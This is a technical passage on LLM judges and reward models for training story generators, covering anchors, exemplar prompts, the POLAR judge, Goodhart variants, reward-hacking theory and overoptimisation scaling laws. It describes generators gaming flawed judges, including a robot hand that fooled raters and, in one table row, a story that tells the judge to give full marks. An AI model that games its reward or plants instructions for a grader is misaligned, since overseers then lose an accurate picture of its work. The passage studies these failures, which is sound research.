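The experiments provide little evidence about overoptimisation. The researchers saved the generator every 100 steps and reported the version that scored best on a validation set, so a decline later in training would not appear in the results. That validation score also came from a language model comparing answers with references.

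Comparing outputs does not make a weak judge accurate. In *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026) tested 13 small language models on picking the best of four answers by rating each one, ranking all four together or comparing them in pairs. Average accuracy was between 17% and 21%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Ranking all four together was the most accurate method but had severe position bias.

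### When every candidate beats every anchor

As the generator improves, the anchors become easier to beat, and eventually they are saturated. In the lighthouse example, all four candidates then beat all four anchors, and each earns 0.4. Because the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the generator learns nothing from the group, even if one story is much better than the others.

The training signal deteriorates as candidates beat the good anchor more often, even before they always beat it. If every candidate beats the poor and fair anchors and has a 90% chance of beating the good one, all the rewards in a group of eight will be equal 43% of the time. At a 99% chance, this rises to 92%. When only one candidate loses, GRPO gives it an advantage of −2.65 and each of the others 0.38. If the judge was wrong about that loss, training strongly penalizes a story that should have won.

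Anchors that are too strong cause the same problem, because every candidate loses. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) measured this for rankings of whole models in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*. They used each of 22 models as the anchor on 750 prompts and compared the resulting ranking with one based on all pairs. OpenAI's o3, the strongest model, beat every other model on about 500 of the prompts, so those prompts gave no information about how the others ranked. The ranking with o3 as the anchor had a correlation of 0.82 with the all-pairs ranking, compared with 0.96 for Gemma 3 27B, a model from the middle of the group. The weakest models were poor anchors too.

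Anchors from the reference policy are well matched to the candidates before training, because both come from the same model. A candidate should then beat an average anchor about half the time. Exemplars from different tiers cover a wider range of quality. A poor exemplar is most useful while the generator is weak, and a good one becomes more useful as the generator improves.

The anchors eventually need replacing. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend recalibrating them to the models under comparison. The method in *OneReward* (2025), a paper on training image generators, does this automatically by producing the comparison images with a running average of the generator's own weights. The paper warns that poor references make the comparisons too easy and may lead to reward hacking.

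Automatic replacement is risky if the judge chooses the new anchors, because they will include any outputs it overrates, and later candidates will then have to beat those. For stories, it would be safer to have readers grade recent outputs and to choose anchors from each tier. The judge may also need updating. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) notes that a judge trained only on the initial generator's outputs can keep rewarding features that no longer distinguish the generator's work from human examples.

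### Putting graded exemplars in the prompt

A language-model judge can use exemplars without training if developers include them in its prompt. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) tests a typical prompt, which contains the task, a description of each mark from 1 to 5, the answer to be marked and, optionally, a reference answer with its own mark. The judge writes feedback and then gives a mark. Each candidate needs only one call, but six story exemplars would add about 6,000 words to that call.

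This design is easy to change, since replacing an exemplar only means editing the prompt, but small edits can shift the judge's marks. Li and colleagues began their study after a single example of a 4-point answer, added to the prompt of a judge for a financial assistant, shifted the marks of unrelated answers. In their experiments, adding a reference with full marks changed 35% to 49% of the marks, depending on the judge and the dataset, and most judges then agreed better with human graders. References marked 1 to 4 were less useful, because several judges moved their marks towards the reference's mark. A judge whose only exemplar is a story labelled "fair" may therefore give too many candidates that label.

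The order of the descriptions matters here too. Listing them from 5 down to 1 instead of 1 up to 5 changed 20% to 46% of the marks, though it sometimes improved agreement with people. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports position bias in this kind of marking across six judges and four datasets. The proposed remedy is to repeat the marking so that each mark appears equally often in each position, then combine the results, which multiplies the number of calls.

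*Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* (2026) tested a set of exemplars much like the three tiers, with one perfect essay, one average and one failed. This fixed set worked better than choosing exemplars by their similarity to the candidate, where very good or very bad examples often misled the judge. But the judge received the fixed set in order from best to worst, and its grades were then too low.

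Exemplars do not replace written criteria. *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models in a bioinformatics course marked too generously when they received graded examples but no rubric. Examples may also need to match the task closely. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) cites a study of search results, which recommended using many examples from the same query. For stories, that would mean several graded exemplars on each topic, which few collections could provide.

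For training, a more important limitation is that graded exemplars may bring a judge's marks closer to the human scale without improving its ranking, which best-of-n and GRPO need. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports that exemplars brought judges' marks for 55 physics essays much closer to the human scale but did not improve their ranking. The test could hardly have shown better ranking, because the human markers' own rankings barely agreed, with an average correlation of 0.05. Generators have also quickly overoptimised judges prompted with graded examples.

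### Training a judge to use a reference

In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a judge, POLAR, specifically to compare a candidate with a reference output. POLAR takes the prompt, the reference and the candidate, and returns one number.

POLAR's first stage of training uses no human labels. One language model writes two continuations of the same text, A₁ and A₂, and a different model writes a third, B₁. With A₁ as the reference, the judge learns to score A₂ above B₁ by minimising

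−log σ( r(A₁, A₂) − r(A₁, B₁) ).

The continuations came from 184 models, including 78 intermediate versions of one model. For the seven-billion-parameter judge, this stage used 3.6 trillion tokens and ran for 175 hours on 912 GPUs. The stage trains the judge to recognise outputs from the same generator, not to assess their quality.

For the second stage of training, people ranked three outputs for each of 150,000 prompts. The best output became the reference, and the judge learned to score the second-best above the worst. This stage raised the smaller POLAR judge's average accuracy on preference tests from 66.3% to 74.0%.

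Those tests had the same format, with the judge given the best answer as a reference and asked to choose the better of the next two. On creative writing, the smaller POLAR judge was right 85.5% of the time, while two much larger conventional judges reached at most 60.5%, even with the reference in their prompts. But an ordinary embedding model, which measures how similar two texts are, reached 78.1%. Much of POLAR's lead there may therefore arise because the second-best answer usually resembles the best one more than the worst does. Across all categories, the embedding model averaged only 65.5%, so similarity was a less reliable guide elsewhere.

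POLAR also did well as a judge for reinforcement learning. Training with the larger version raised Llama-3.1-8B's average score on 20 benchmarks from 47.4 to 56.3, compared with 49.6 after training with WorldPM, a conventional judge with ten times as many parameters.

A second generator, InternLM3-8B, shows how much each part contributed.

| Training method | Average over 20 benchmarks |
|---|---|
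| No further training | 56.5 |
| Direct imitation of the references | 56.4 |
| Conventional judge, same human rankings | 59.7 |
| Judge with references, no first stage | 60.8 |
| Full POLAR judge | 63.2 |

The references added about one point, and the first stage of training added more than two. Imitating the references directly did not help, so exposing the generator to better answers does not alone explain the gain.

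The main drawback is that every training prompt needs a reference. Dou and colleagues used 1.25 million prompts and took the references from strong models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. They acknowledge that producing and checking references takes substantial resources. Their early tests suggest that a reference for one prompt can work for another that requires similar reasoning, which could reduce the number of references needed. They also expect several references per prompt to make the reward less noisy, especially for open-ended tasks.

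### Resembling a good story and being good

A reference shows one way to do a task well, but a short story can succeed in many ways. One of Dou and colleagues' examples shows this difficulty. The task was to summarise the first *Dune* novel in one short, witty sentence, and POLAR scored six candidates against a reference.

| Candidate | POLAR's score |
|---|---|
| Exact copy of the reference | 0.47 |
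| Different, but concise and witty | −6.92 |
| Near copy with factual errors | −7.71 |
| Witty but too long | −8.43 |
| Accurate but not witty | −8.65 |
| Witty, but covers later books too | −10.36 |

The researchers present this as evidence that POLAR measures more than surface similarity. The ranking supports that claim, since the original summary beats the near copy, which shares most of the reference's wording. But it leads by only 0.8 points and trails the exact copy by 7.4. If these six candidates formed a GRPO group, the exact copy's advantage would be 2.13 and the original summary's almost zero. Training would strongly reinforce the copy and do almost nothing to reinforce a good answer that took a different approach.

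A generator that is never shown the references will rarely copy one exactly, but it can still learn what they have in common, such as their length, tone or usual kind of ending. If one model wrote all the references, the generator may drift towards that model's style, and readers may find the stories increasingly alike.

Comparison with anchors carries less of this risk because the judge chooses the better text, so a candidate can beat a good anchor without resembling it at all. Developers who use references can test for the problem by pairing good stories that differ from the reference with weak imitations of it. If the judge often ranks the imitations higher, it is rewarding resemblance at the expense of quality.

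## Why searching for a high score finds the judge's errors

A story can earn a high score because it is good or because the judge has overrated it. Picking the highest-scoring story, or training the generator towards high scores, therefore favours overrated stories as well as good ones. How much harm this does depends on where the judge's errors come from.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four ways in which optimisation drives a measure and a goal apart.

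| Variant | What goes wrong | Example with a story judge |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for high scores also selects for lucky errors | The top-scoring story is good, but less good than its score |
| Extremal | High scores lie outside the range where score and quality went together | Longer exemplars were better, so the generator writes stories four times as long |
| Causal | Changing a trait that accompanied quality doesn't change the quality | Careful drafts had more detail, so the generator adds detail without care |
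| Adversarial | An agent with other goals exploits the measure | The story contains a sentence instructing the judge to give full marks |

### Selection favours lucky scores

Suppose the judge's score is the story's gold reward plus an error:

proxy = gold + error.

Suppose gold and error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their variances add, so the proxy has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning story's score averages 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.5.

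To find the winner's quality, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use a standard formula. When both means are zero, a story with score s has an expected gold reward of

s × Var(gold) / [ Var(gold) + Var(error) ].

With equal variances, the fraction is one half, so the winner's gold reward averages about 1.8 and the other half of its score is error.

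| Stories drawn | Winner's proxy reward | Winner's gold reward | Gold reward with a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The gap between the proxy and gold scores widens with every row of the table, but the gold score never falls. Independent, normally distributed error only makes the gains smaller than they look. Gao and colleagues measured gold rewards that did fall, and concluded that something else must have caused the drop.

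Equal variances are a plausible assumption. A judge with this much error would still put 75% of random pairs in the right order, which is close to the LitBench story judge's 78% agreement with human preferences.

A noisier judge gives its top-ranked story a higher score, even though that story is worse on average. If the standard deviation of the judge's error rises from 1 to 2, the average score of the highest-scoring of 100 stories rises from 3.5 to 5.6, while its average gold reward falls from 1.8 to 1.1. A developer who compared two judges by their winners' scores would choose the worse judge.

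The score also becomes less informative among the top stories. In the equal-variance example, its correlation with quality is 0.71 over all stories but about 0.29 among those scoring above 3.5. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) prove in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* that this correlation tends to zero as the cut-off rises, even though average quality keeps improving. They call this effect benign, and it means that a weak correlation among the top scorers does not prove overoptimisation.

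The number of labels limits the gain too. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, treat optimisation as choosing among outputs of normally distributed quality after seeing M comparisons. If σ is the standard deviation of quality, K the KL budget and p the share of outputs relevant to a given prompt, the average gain cannot exceed

σ √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

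The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M outputs, and the model assumes that the labels give no information about the rest. The system can therefore do no better than the best relevant labelled output. If pM is 1,000, the limit is 3.9 standard deviations, and a hundred times as many comparisons raise it only to 4.9. Real judges do learn something about unlabelled outputs, but peak quality in the researchers' experiments with learned judges still grew roughly as the model predicts.

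### When a few errors are enormous

Very large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution but not under a heavy-tailed one, in which the chance of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. One example is Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, in which about one draw in a thousand exceeds 10.

The table compares normally distributed errors with errors from that t-distribution. In both cases, quality is normally distributed with standard deviation 1. Each figure is the average gold reward of the stories that score above the cut-off.

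| Cut-off on the proxy | Normal error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 2.68 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 5.10 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 10.05 | 0.15 |

When the judge's errors are heavy-tailed, selecting moderately for high scores yields better stories, but selecting more strongly undoes the gain. Nearly all the stories scoring above 20 are ordinary ones that the judge hugely overrated, because these are far more common than excellent stories that it moderately overrated.

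Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that average quality returns to where it started as the score cut-off rises, if the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does. If the error is independent but light-tailed, average quality rises without limit, provided that quality has no upper bound.

A KL penalty is meant to prevent such failures by keeping the generator close to the reference policy, but Kwa and colleagues show that it may not work if the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed. In that case, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average score while diverging arbitrarily little from the reference policy.

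In the construction, a tiny fraction of outputs get enormous scores. Suppose the reference policy's scores follow the same t-distribution, so that about one output in a billion scores above 1,000. A new policy raises the share of those outputs to 1% and otherwise leaves the generator unchanged. The average score rises by about 15 points, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. Raising the share of outputs that score above 100,000 to 0.01% adds the same 15 points with a KL divergence of only 0.0024 nats. The figure for best-of-16 is 1.8 nats. Quality barely changes under either new policy, because at least 99% of the outputs are unchanged.

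Best-of-n cannot do this, because it multiplies the probability of any output by at most n. An output with a one-in-a-billion chance has at most a 16-in-a-billion chance after best-of-16. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that the proxy score under best-of-n grows only slowly with n for a broad class of tails, which excludes power laws such as the t-distribution. This limit applies only to the proxy score, and quality can still fall back to its starting level when n is very large, as in the table.

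The result about the KL penalty doesn't require errors to be independent of quality, but it does require quality to be light-tailed. Without that condition, the average gold reward could fall without limit, according to *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a post on the same result. The theorem shows only that bad policies with high scores and low divergence exist. Whether training finds one depends on how it proceeds, and Kwa and colleagues think score and divergence would more likely grow together.

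Two open reward models were tested for heavy-tailed scores. In the clearest test, Starling 7B-alpha scored 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model, and the scores looked approximately normal. On strings of random tokens, the other model's scores were light-tailed, while Starling's results were ambiguous. Light-tailed scores make it likely, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too.

Many judges avoid this problem because their scores are bounded. A judge that marks stories from 0 to 100 cannot be wrong by 1,000 points. GRPO also limits the effect of extreme scores, because no output in a group of eight can have an advantage above 2.65. Heavy tails are therefore a danger for unbounded scores, but they are probably not the usual reason that learned judges fail.

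### When errors depend on quality

Kwa and colleagues suggest instead that quality fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments because the judge's errors are not independent of quality.

In one example, the judge is exact on very good and very bad outputs but erratic on ordinary ones. The top scorers are then mostly ordinary outputs that the judge scored too high by mistake, and selecting for higher scores stops improving quality beyond a fixed point. A story judge could have this flaw, because the fair tier is probably the hardest to label.

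A simple correlation between quality and the judge's error doesn't explain why average quality rises and then falls as the score increases. If quality and error are jointly normal, average quality is a linear function of the score, so it either rises or falls over the whole range. An ordinary test would expose a judge whose higher scores go with lower average quality.

Sampling more outputs can help at first and then hurt if the judge's scores vary more for bad outputs than for good ones. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) examines a judge that gives correct answers higher scores on average but gives wrong answers more variable ones. Suppose good stories' scores have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, while weak stories' scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5. The highest-scoring story will probably be a good one in a small sample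 but a weak one in a large sample, because weak stories' greater spread produces more of the extremely high scores.

With μ for the means, σ for the standard deviations, c for correct and w for wrong, the paper estimates the turning point as

n* = exp[ (μ_c − μ_w)² / ( 2(σ_w − σ_c)² ) ].

This gives 7 for the story example, and about 3,000 if the means are 2 points apart instead of 1. The formula is only a rough guide, especially at small n. In the first case, the best weak story's average score catches up at about 27 stories of each kind, not 7.

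Quality can also fall below its starting level. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless and strong when it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example of the strong form in which the largest errors are most likely on the worst outputs. As the required score rises, the average quality of the outputs that meet it falls to its minimum.

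A judge's average accuracy is a poor guide to how well searching for a high score will work, because the result depends on the judge's errors among the outputs it ranks highest. *Whether or Where?* (2026) finds that, on the reward-model benchmark PPE, these errors were concentrated in code generation. Developers may therefore need a different limit on n, the number of outputs sampled per prompt, for each kind of task.

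### Stories the judge has never seen

The labelled examples cover a small part of what a generator can write. The labels correct the judge's mistakes within that part, but the judge's scores for other outputs are extrapolations.

Suppose story quality depends only on length, and a story of x thousand words has quality 4x − x². The labelled examples are spread evenly between 500 and 1,500 words. A judge that fits the best straight line to them gives a story the score 2x + 0.92.

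| Length in words | Gold reward | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.75 | 1.92 |
| 1,000 | 3.00 | 2.92 |
| 1,500 | 3.75 | 3.92 |
| 2,000 | 4.00 | 4.92 |
| 3,000 | 3.00 | 6.92 |
| 4,000 | 0 | 8.92 |

The line explains 98% of the variation in quality among the exemplars, and a held-out test set from the same collection would give about the same figure. As a generator writes longer stories, their quality rises until they reach 2,000 words and then falls, but their scores keep rising. This error is not due to chance, and collecting more exemplars of 500 to 1,500 words would hardly change the line.

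This is the extremal variant. Gao and colleagues expect it to be the main cause of the falls they measured, and in other experiments they had seen optimised generators write very long answers. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of agents, compares the regressional variant to interpolation and the extremal variant to extrapolation. It describes the extremal variant as harder to anticipate, because behaviour can change sharply beyond the familiar range.

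Training reaches such outputs more easily than best-of-n does, because each training step can make slightly longer stories more common, and the next batch then contains even longer ones.

Searching for a high score resembles attacking an image classifier. Many kinds of neural networks have adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone alters slightly, by deliberate search, until the network gets them wrong. The network may still be highly accurate on ordinary images, because a random sample almost never contains such an input. A generator in training searches more crudely, guided only by scores. It need not intend to deceive, unlike the agent in Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial variant.

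Suppose one story in 100,000 contains a phrase that the judge badly overrates. A random test set of 3,000 stories has a 3% chance of including one. An InstructGPT training run scores 256,000 outputs, so it would have a 92% chance of producing one even if the generator never changed. Once a story with the phrase receives a large advantage, training makes the phrase more common.

Some adversarial inputs are too improbable to matter. Kwa and colleagues searched for token sequences that the Starling reward model would score highly. The best one scored 2.2, against 0.3 for ordinary answers, but the Llama model would write it with a probability of about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. A policy that used it 1% of the time would have a divergence of over 13 nats from the Llama model and gain less than 0.03 points. The dangerous blind spots are outputs too rare to show up in a test set that the generator still writes often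 enough for training to sample.

### Traits that only accompany quality

A judge's scores can also be misleading for outputs that resemble its training examples. Suppose careful drafts tend to contain more sensory detail, and the judge learns to reward detail. Best-of-16 then picks detailed drafts, which are usually the careful ones, so quality improves. But training the generator on the judge's scores can teach it to add detail without writing more carefully, which raises the scores without improving the stories.

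Manheim and Garrabrant call this causal because the optimiser intervenes on the trait and breaks its link with quality. Gao and colleagues give a similar example in which informative answers are longer, but lengthening an answer doesn't make it informative. They expect the causal variant to look much like the regressional one in their data, with quality lagging behind the score. The difference matters for testing because a judge that works well for best-of-n may fail when training uses the same scores.

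### Copying the raters' mistakes

The errors described so far are differences between the judge's scores and the reader's true opinion of quality, which the labels are meant to record. A judge without these errors would reproduce the reader's grades exactly, including the wrong ones.

In a 2017 OpenAI experiment, people compared videos of a simulated robot hand that was learning to grasp a ball. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp to the raters. The reward model had learned the raters' judgements correctly, but those judgements were wrong.

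Readers who grade hundreds of stories could make a similar mistake by reading the openings closely and skimming the rest. Their grades would then mostly reflect the openings. A judge that copied their grading perfectly would push the generator towards strong openings and careless endings. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how optimisation exploits habits that reliably won raters' approval, such as an authoritative tone or neat formatting.

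Rater error is harder to detect than the other causes because new grades from the same raters rise along with the judge's score, whereas they would fall if the judge had extrapolated badly. More labels of the same kind only train the judge to reproduce the raters' errors more closely. Finding the problem requires a better measure of quality, such as grades from readers who have time to finish each story and discuss it.

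Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments cannot capture judge errors caused by wrong labels. Their gold reward is a learned model that both supplies the labels and measures the results, so the labels are correct by definition.

### A proxy that could never mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask what a judge would need to be completely safe to optimise. They call a proxy and a gold reward hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

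gold(π) < gold(π′) and proxy(π) > proxy(π′),

where each term is the policy's average reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising it can never lower the gold reward.

The condition is much stricter than putting every story in the right order. Suppose poor, fair and good stories have gold rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and the judge scores them 0, 1 and 1.1. This judge ranks every pair from different tiers correctly.

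| Generator | Average gold reward | Average judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Always writes fair stories | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Writes 80% good stories and 20% poor ones | 1.6 | 0.88 |

The judge gives the worse generator the higher average. It ranks the stories correctly but gets the gaps between their scores wrong, and those gaps affect the average because a generator produces a mixture of stories. This judge would be unhackable over all such mixtures only if it scored a good story exactly 2 or gave every story the same score.

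Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if the set of possible policies includes every small variation of some policy, an unhackable proxy must rank all policies exactly as the gold reward does, unless one of the two rewards is constant. The result still holds if we consider only policies that the proxy rates as nearly optimal.

Unhackability is easier to achieve over a finite set of policies. In the paper's example, a robot can clean any combination of three rooms, all equally valuable to the owner. A reward that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable over the eight possible choices, but one that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A useful unhackable proxy always exists for a finite set, subject to a minor technical condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds to the original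 theorem. Best-of-n on one topic also involves a finite set, because it chooses a single story from a fixed list. A judge that ranks those stories correctly will always choose the best one.

The theorem shows that almost every learned judge is hackable, but it gives little information about how often hacking occurs. Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as arguably too strict, because a single reversal between two policies makes a judge hackable even if training would never reach those policies. In the example, the judge is hackable, but training that fully maximised its score would still produce a generator that wrote only good stories.

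### Errors that do no harm, and some that help

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, therefore examine which outputs training moves the generator towards. They analyse policy gradient, the family of methods that includes PPO and GRPO, and sort a judge's errors by their effect on the gold reward.

Two kinds of error are usually harmless. If the judge's wrong score for an output is still below the generator's current average, training pushes the output's probability down anyway, so it makes little difference if the judge mistakes a very bad story for a merely bad one. An error on an extremely improbable output has a negligible effect during a run of limited length.

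An error can even help if it lowers the score of a mediocre output. In the simplest version of their model, training raises an output's log-probability, relative to the others, at a rate equal to

(its current probability) × (its reward − the average reward).

Suppose the best output has a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and everything else −1. The generator starts with probabilities of 1% for the best, 10% for the mediocre and 89% for the rest, so the average reward is −0.80. Multiplying each output's probability by how far its reward exceeds the average gives a growth rate of 0.01 × 1.80, or 0.018, for the best output and 0.10 × 1.60, or 0.16, for the mediocre one. The mediocre output grows about nine times as fast because the generator produces it more often.

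As it takes over, the average reward approaches 0.8. The best output's lead over that average shrinks to 0.2, and its probability may have fallen too, so progress almost stops. Shang and colleagues prove that this stall can last arbitrarily long if the best output starts out rare enough.

Now suppose the judge wrongly gives the mediocre output −1. The average reward becomes −0.98, and only the best output is above it. Training moves straight towards the best output, and the gold reward rises faster than it would with a perfect judge. A judge that treats competent but formulaic stories as poor might help a generator in the same way, provided the generator already writes a good story now and then.

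By the same reasoning, a bad output can cause harm without getting the highest score. If it is common and the judge gives it a mediocre score, training can stall on it.

The theory covers a simplified model with one prompt and exact gradients, but an experiment with a real language model showed a similar stall. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO to satisfy two constraints in each answer. When one constraint was much easier at the start, giving half marks for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only fully correct answers could teach it both. In some other cases, half marks worked and all-or-nothing rewards failed. In the theory, a mediocre output need not block progress if it shares features with the best one.

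These findings weaken the case for choosing a judge by its ranking accuracy, which counts all mistakes equally. Shang and colleagues tested a version that ignores a ranking mistake when the judge scores all the worse outputs below the generator's average. They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, measured the gains with another reward model as the gold standard, and compared both versions of accuracy with those gains. The new version usually predicted the gains better, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

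## How much optimisation a fixed judge can bear

Optimising against a flawed judge usually improves a generator's outputs at first and later makes them worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured when the decline begins by optimising generators well past that point. Most later studies use their experimental design.

### A model in place of the raters

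Tracing the whole rise and fall takes far more grades than people can supply, so Gao and colleagues used a six-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT in place of human raters and treated its score as the gold reward. A generator wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the gold model labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as better. This produced 100,000 comparisons. The researchers kept 10,000 for testing and trained judges of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest.

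They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter generator against each fixed judge, using either best-of-n or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model. They set the reference policy's average gold reward to zero and measured gains in standard deviations of the gold score.

Their formulas use the distance d = √KL, because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. If R is the average gold reward, the fitted laws are

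best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

In both formulas, α sets how fast quality rises at first and β sets how fast the gains shrink. The values differ between the two methods and between judges.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula for the best-of-n law after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement-learning law has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot hold very close to the reference policy, but the alternatives they tried either fitted worse or needed an extra parameter.

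### Where the peaks fall

For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd. It reaches zero at

d = α/2β, where R = α²/4β.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, which reaches zero at

d = exp(α/β − 1), where R = β exp(α/β − 1).

Suppose a story judge has α = 0.8 and β = 0.2 (invented values) under best-of-n. The peak is at d = 2, or 4 nats, which corresponds to drawing about 147 stories.

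| Stories drawn | KL (nats) | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.72 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.53 |

The curve is flat near its peak. Sixteen draws give 90% of the best possible gain, so a developer who doesn't know where the peak is loses little by stopping well short of it. The margin for overshooting is also wide, since the gold reward returns to zero only at 16 nats, or about 24 million draws.

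Suppose the same judge has α = 0.5 and β = 0.2 under reinforcement learning. The gold reward peaks at 0.90 when d = e^1.5, or about 4.5, which corresponds to 20 nats. At 80 nats it has fallen to 0.55.

The invented numbers follow the pattern that Gao and colleagues found. Reinforcement learning needed much more divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the outputs and to overoptimise them. The divergence of best-of-n grows only with log n, but in reinforcement learning each step starts from the previous one, and without a KL penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. A safe limit in nats for one method therefore can't be used to set a limit for the other. The methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy reward, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

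### What size, labels and a KL penalty changed

Larger judges led to better generators. Under reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted judges of every size, and β fell smoothly as the judge grew. Even a small fall in β moves the peak a long way, because the peak's position depends exponentially on α/β. In the example, lowering β from 0.20 to 0.16 moves the peak from 20 nats to 70 and raises its height from 0.90 to 1.34. Under best-of-n, the same change moves the peak only from 4 nats to 6.25.

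More labels also helped, but only above a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, judges of all sizes did little better than guessing, which gives a Bradley–Terry loss of log 2, or 0.693. Repeating the same labels helped much less than adding new ones. One pass through 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss on test pairs to 0.686, and four passes reduced it to 0.684, while a single pass through 8,000 comparisons reduced it to 0.655. The threshold may be specific to this experiment, since Gao and colleagues mention that other internal results contradicted their finding that larger judges need as many labels as smaller ones to do much better than guessing.

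Generator size mattered less than expected. A six-billion-parameter generator gained less gold reward than a smaller one because it started from a higher level, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence. The experiment covered only these two sizes.

For a given divergence, adding a KL penalty raised the proxy reward but not the gold reward. Its effect on quality was similar to that of stopping the run earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend heavily on their training settings.

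### The same curve without a separate judge

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the generator on labelled pairs and skips the judge. If y₊ is the better output and y₋ the worse one, its loss is

−log σ( c · [ log π(y₊)/π_ref(y₊) − log π(y₋)/π_ref(y₋) ] ).

This is the Bradley–Terry loss with c · log(π/π_ref) in place of the judge's score, so the generator acts as its own judge. A smaller c lets the generator move further from the reference policy.

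Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, looked for overoptimisation in DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of c. GPT-4 compared each model-written summary with the one in the dataset, and the model's win rate served as the gold reward.

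Quality rose and then fell with all three methods. Runs with a loose constraint peaked after about a quarter of the data, so their decline began before the generator had seen any example twice. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning law fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about as well, so these data don't favour one law over the other.

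The smallest model overoptimised almost immediately, while the largest, trained with IPO, showed little or no decline. Gao and colleagues had found that generator size had little effect on overoptimisation, but in DPO the same model serves as generator and judge, so a larger generator is also a larger judge.

DPO's own weakness is that its loss depends only on the outputs in the labelled pairs. Suppose one reader prefers story A to story B, another prefers B to A, and neither has seen story C. If the reference policy writes A and B equally often, the loss is lowest whenever the generator does too. The generator could write each half the time, or it could almost never write either and nearly always write C. When Rafailov and colleagues trained a small network on a toy version of this problem, with a single labelled pair, all three methods moved substantial probability to outputs outside the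 data.

### How much more labels can buy

Gao and colleagues varied the number of labels but found no clean law for its effect. The two limits that Aouad and colleagues derived in September 2026 supply one. Without the constants, the best attainable gain from M comparisons and a budget of K nats grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

The proof gives an upper bound on the gain from each resource. Raising the mean of a normal distribution by g standard deviations requires a KL divergence of at least g²/2 nats, so a divergence of K nats can raise it by at most √(2K) standard deviations. The gain from labels is limited by the expected quality of the best labelled output, which for 2M normal draws is at most √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the mean.

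Aouad and colleagues construct a system that comes close to these ceilings. It takes about √(2M) outputs and uses the M comparisons to compare every pair, which ranks them completely. For each prompt, it draws about e^K of the relevant outputs at random and returns the best, which keeps it within the budget. The logarithm of √(2M) is half the logarithm of 2M, so for large M the system reaches at least 1/√2, or 71%, of the ceiling. If the labels are noisy, the system ranks outputs by their share of wins, and the loss from wrong labels disappears as the set grows.

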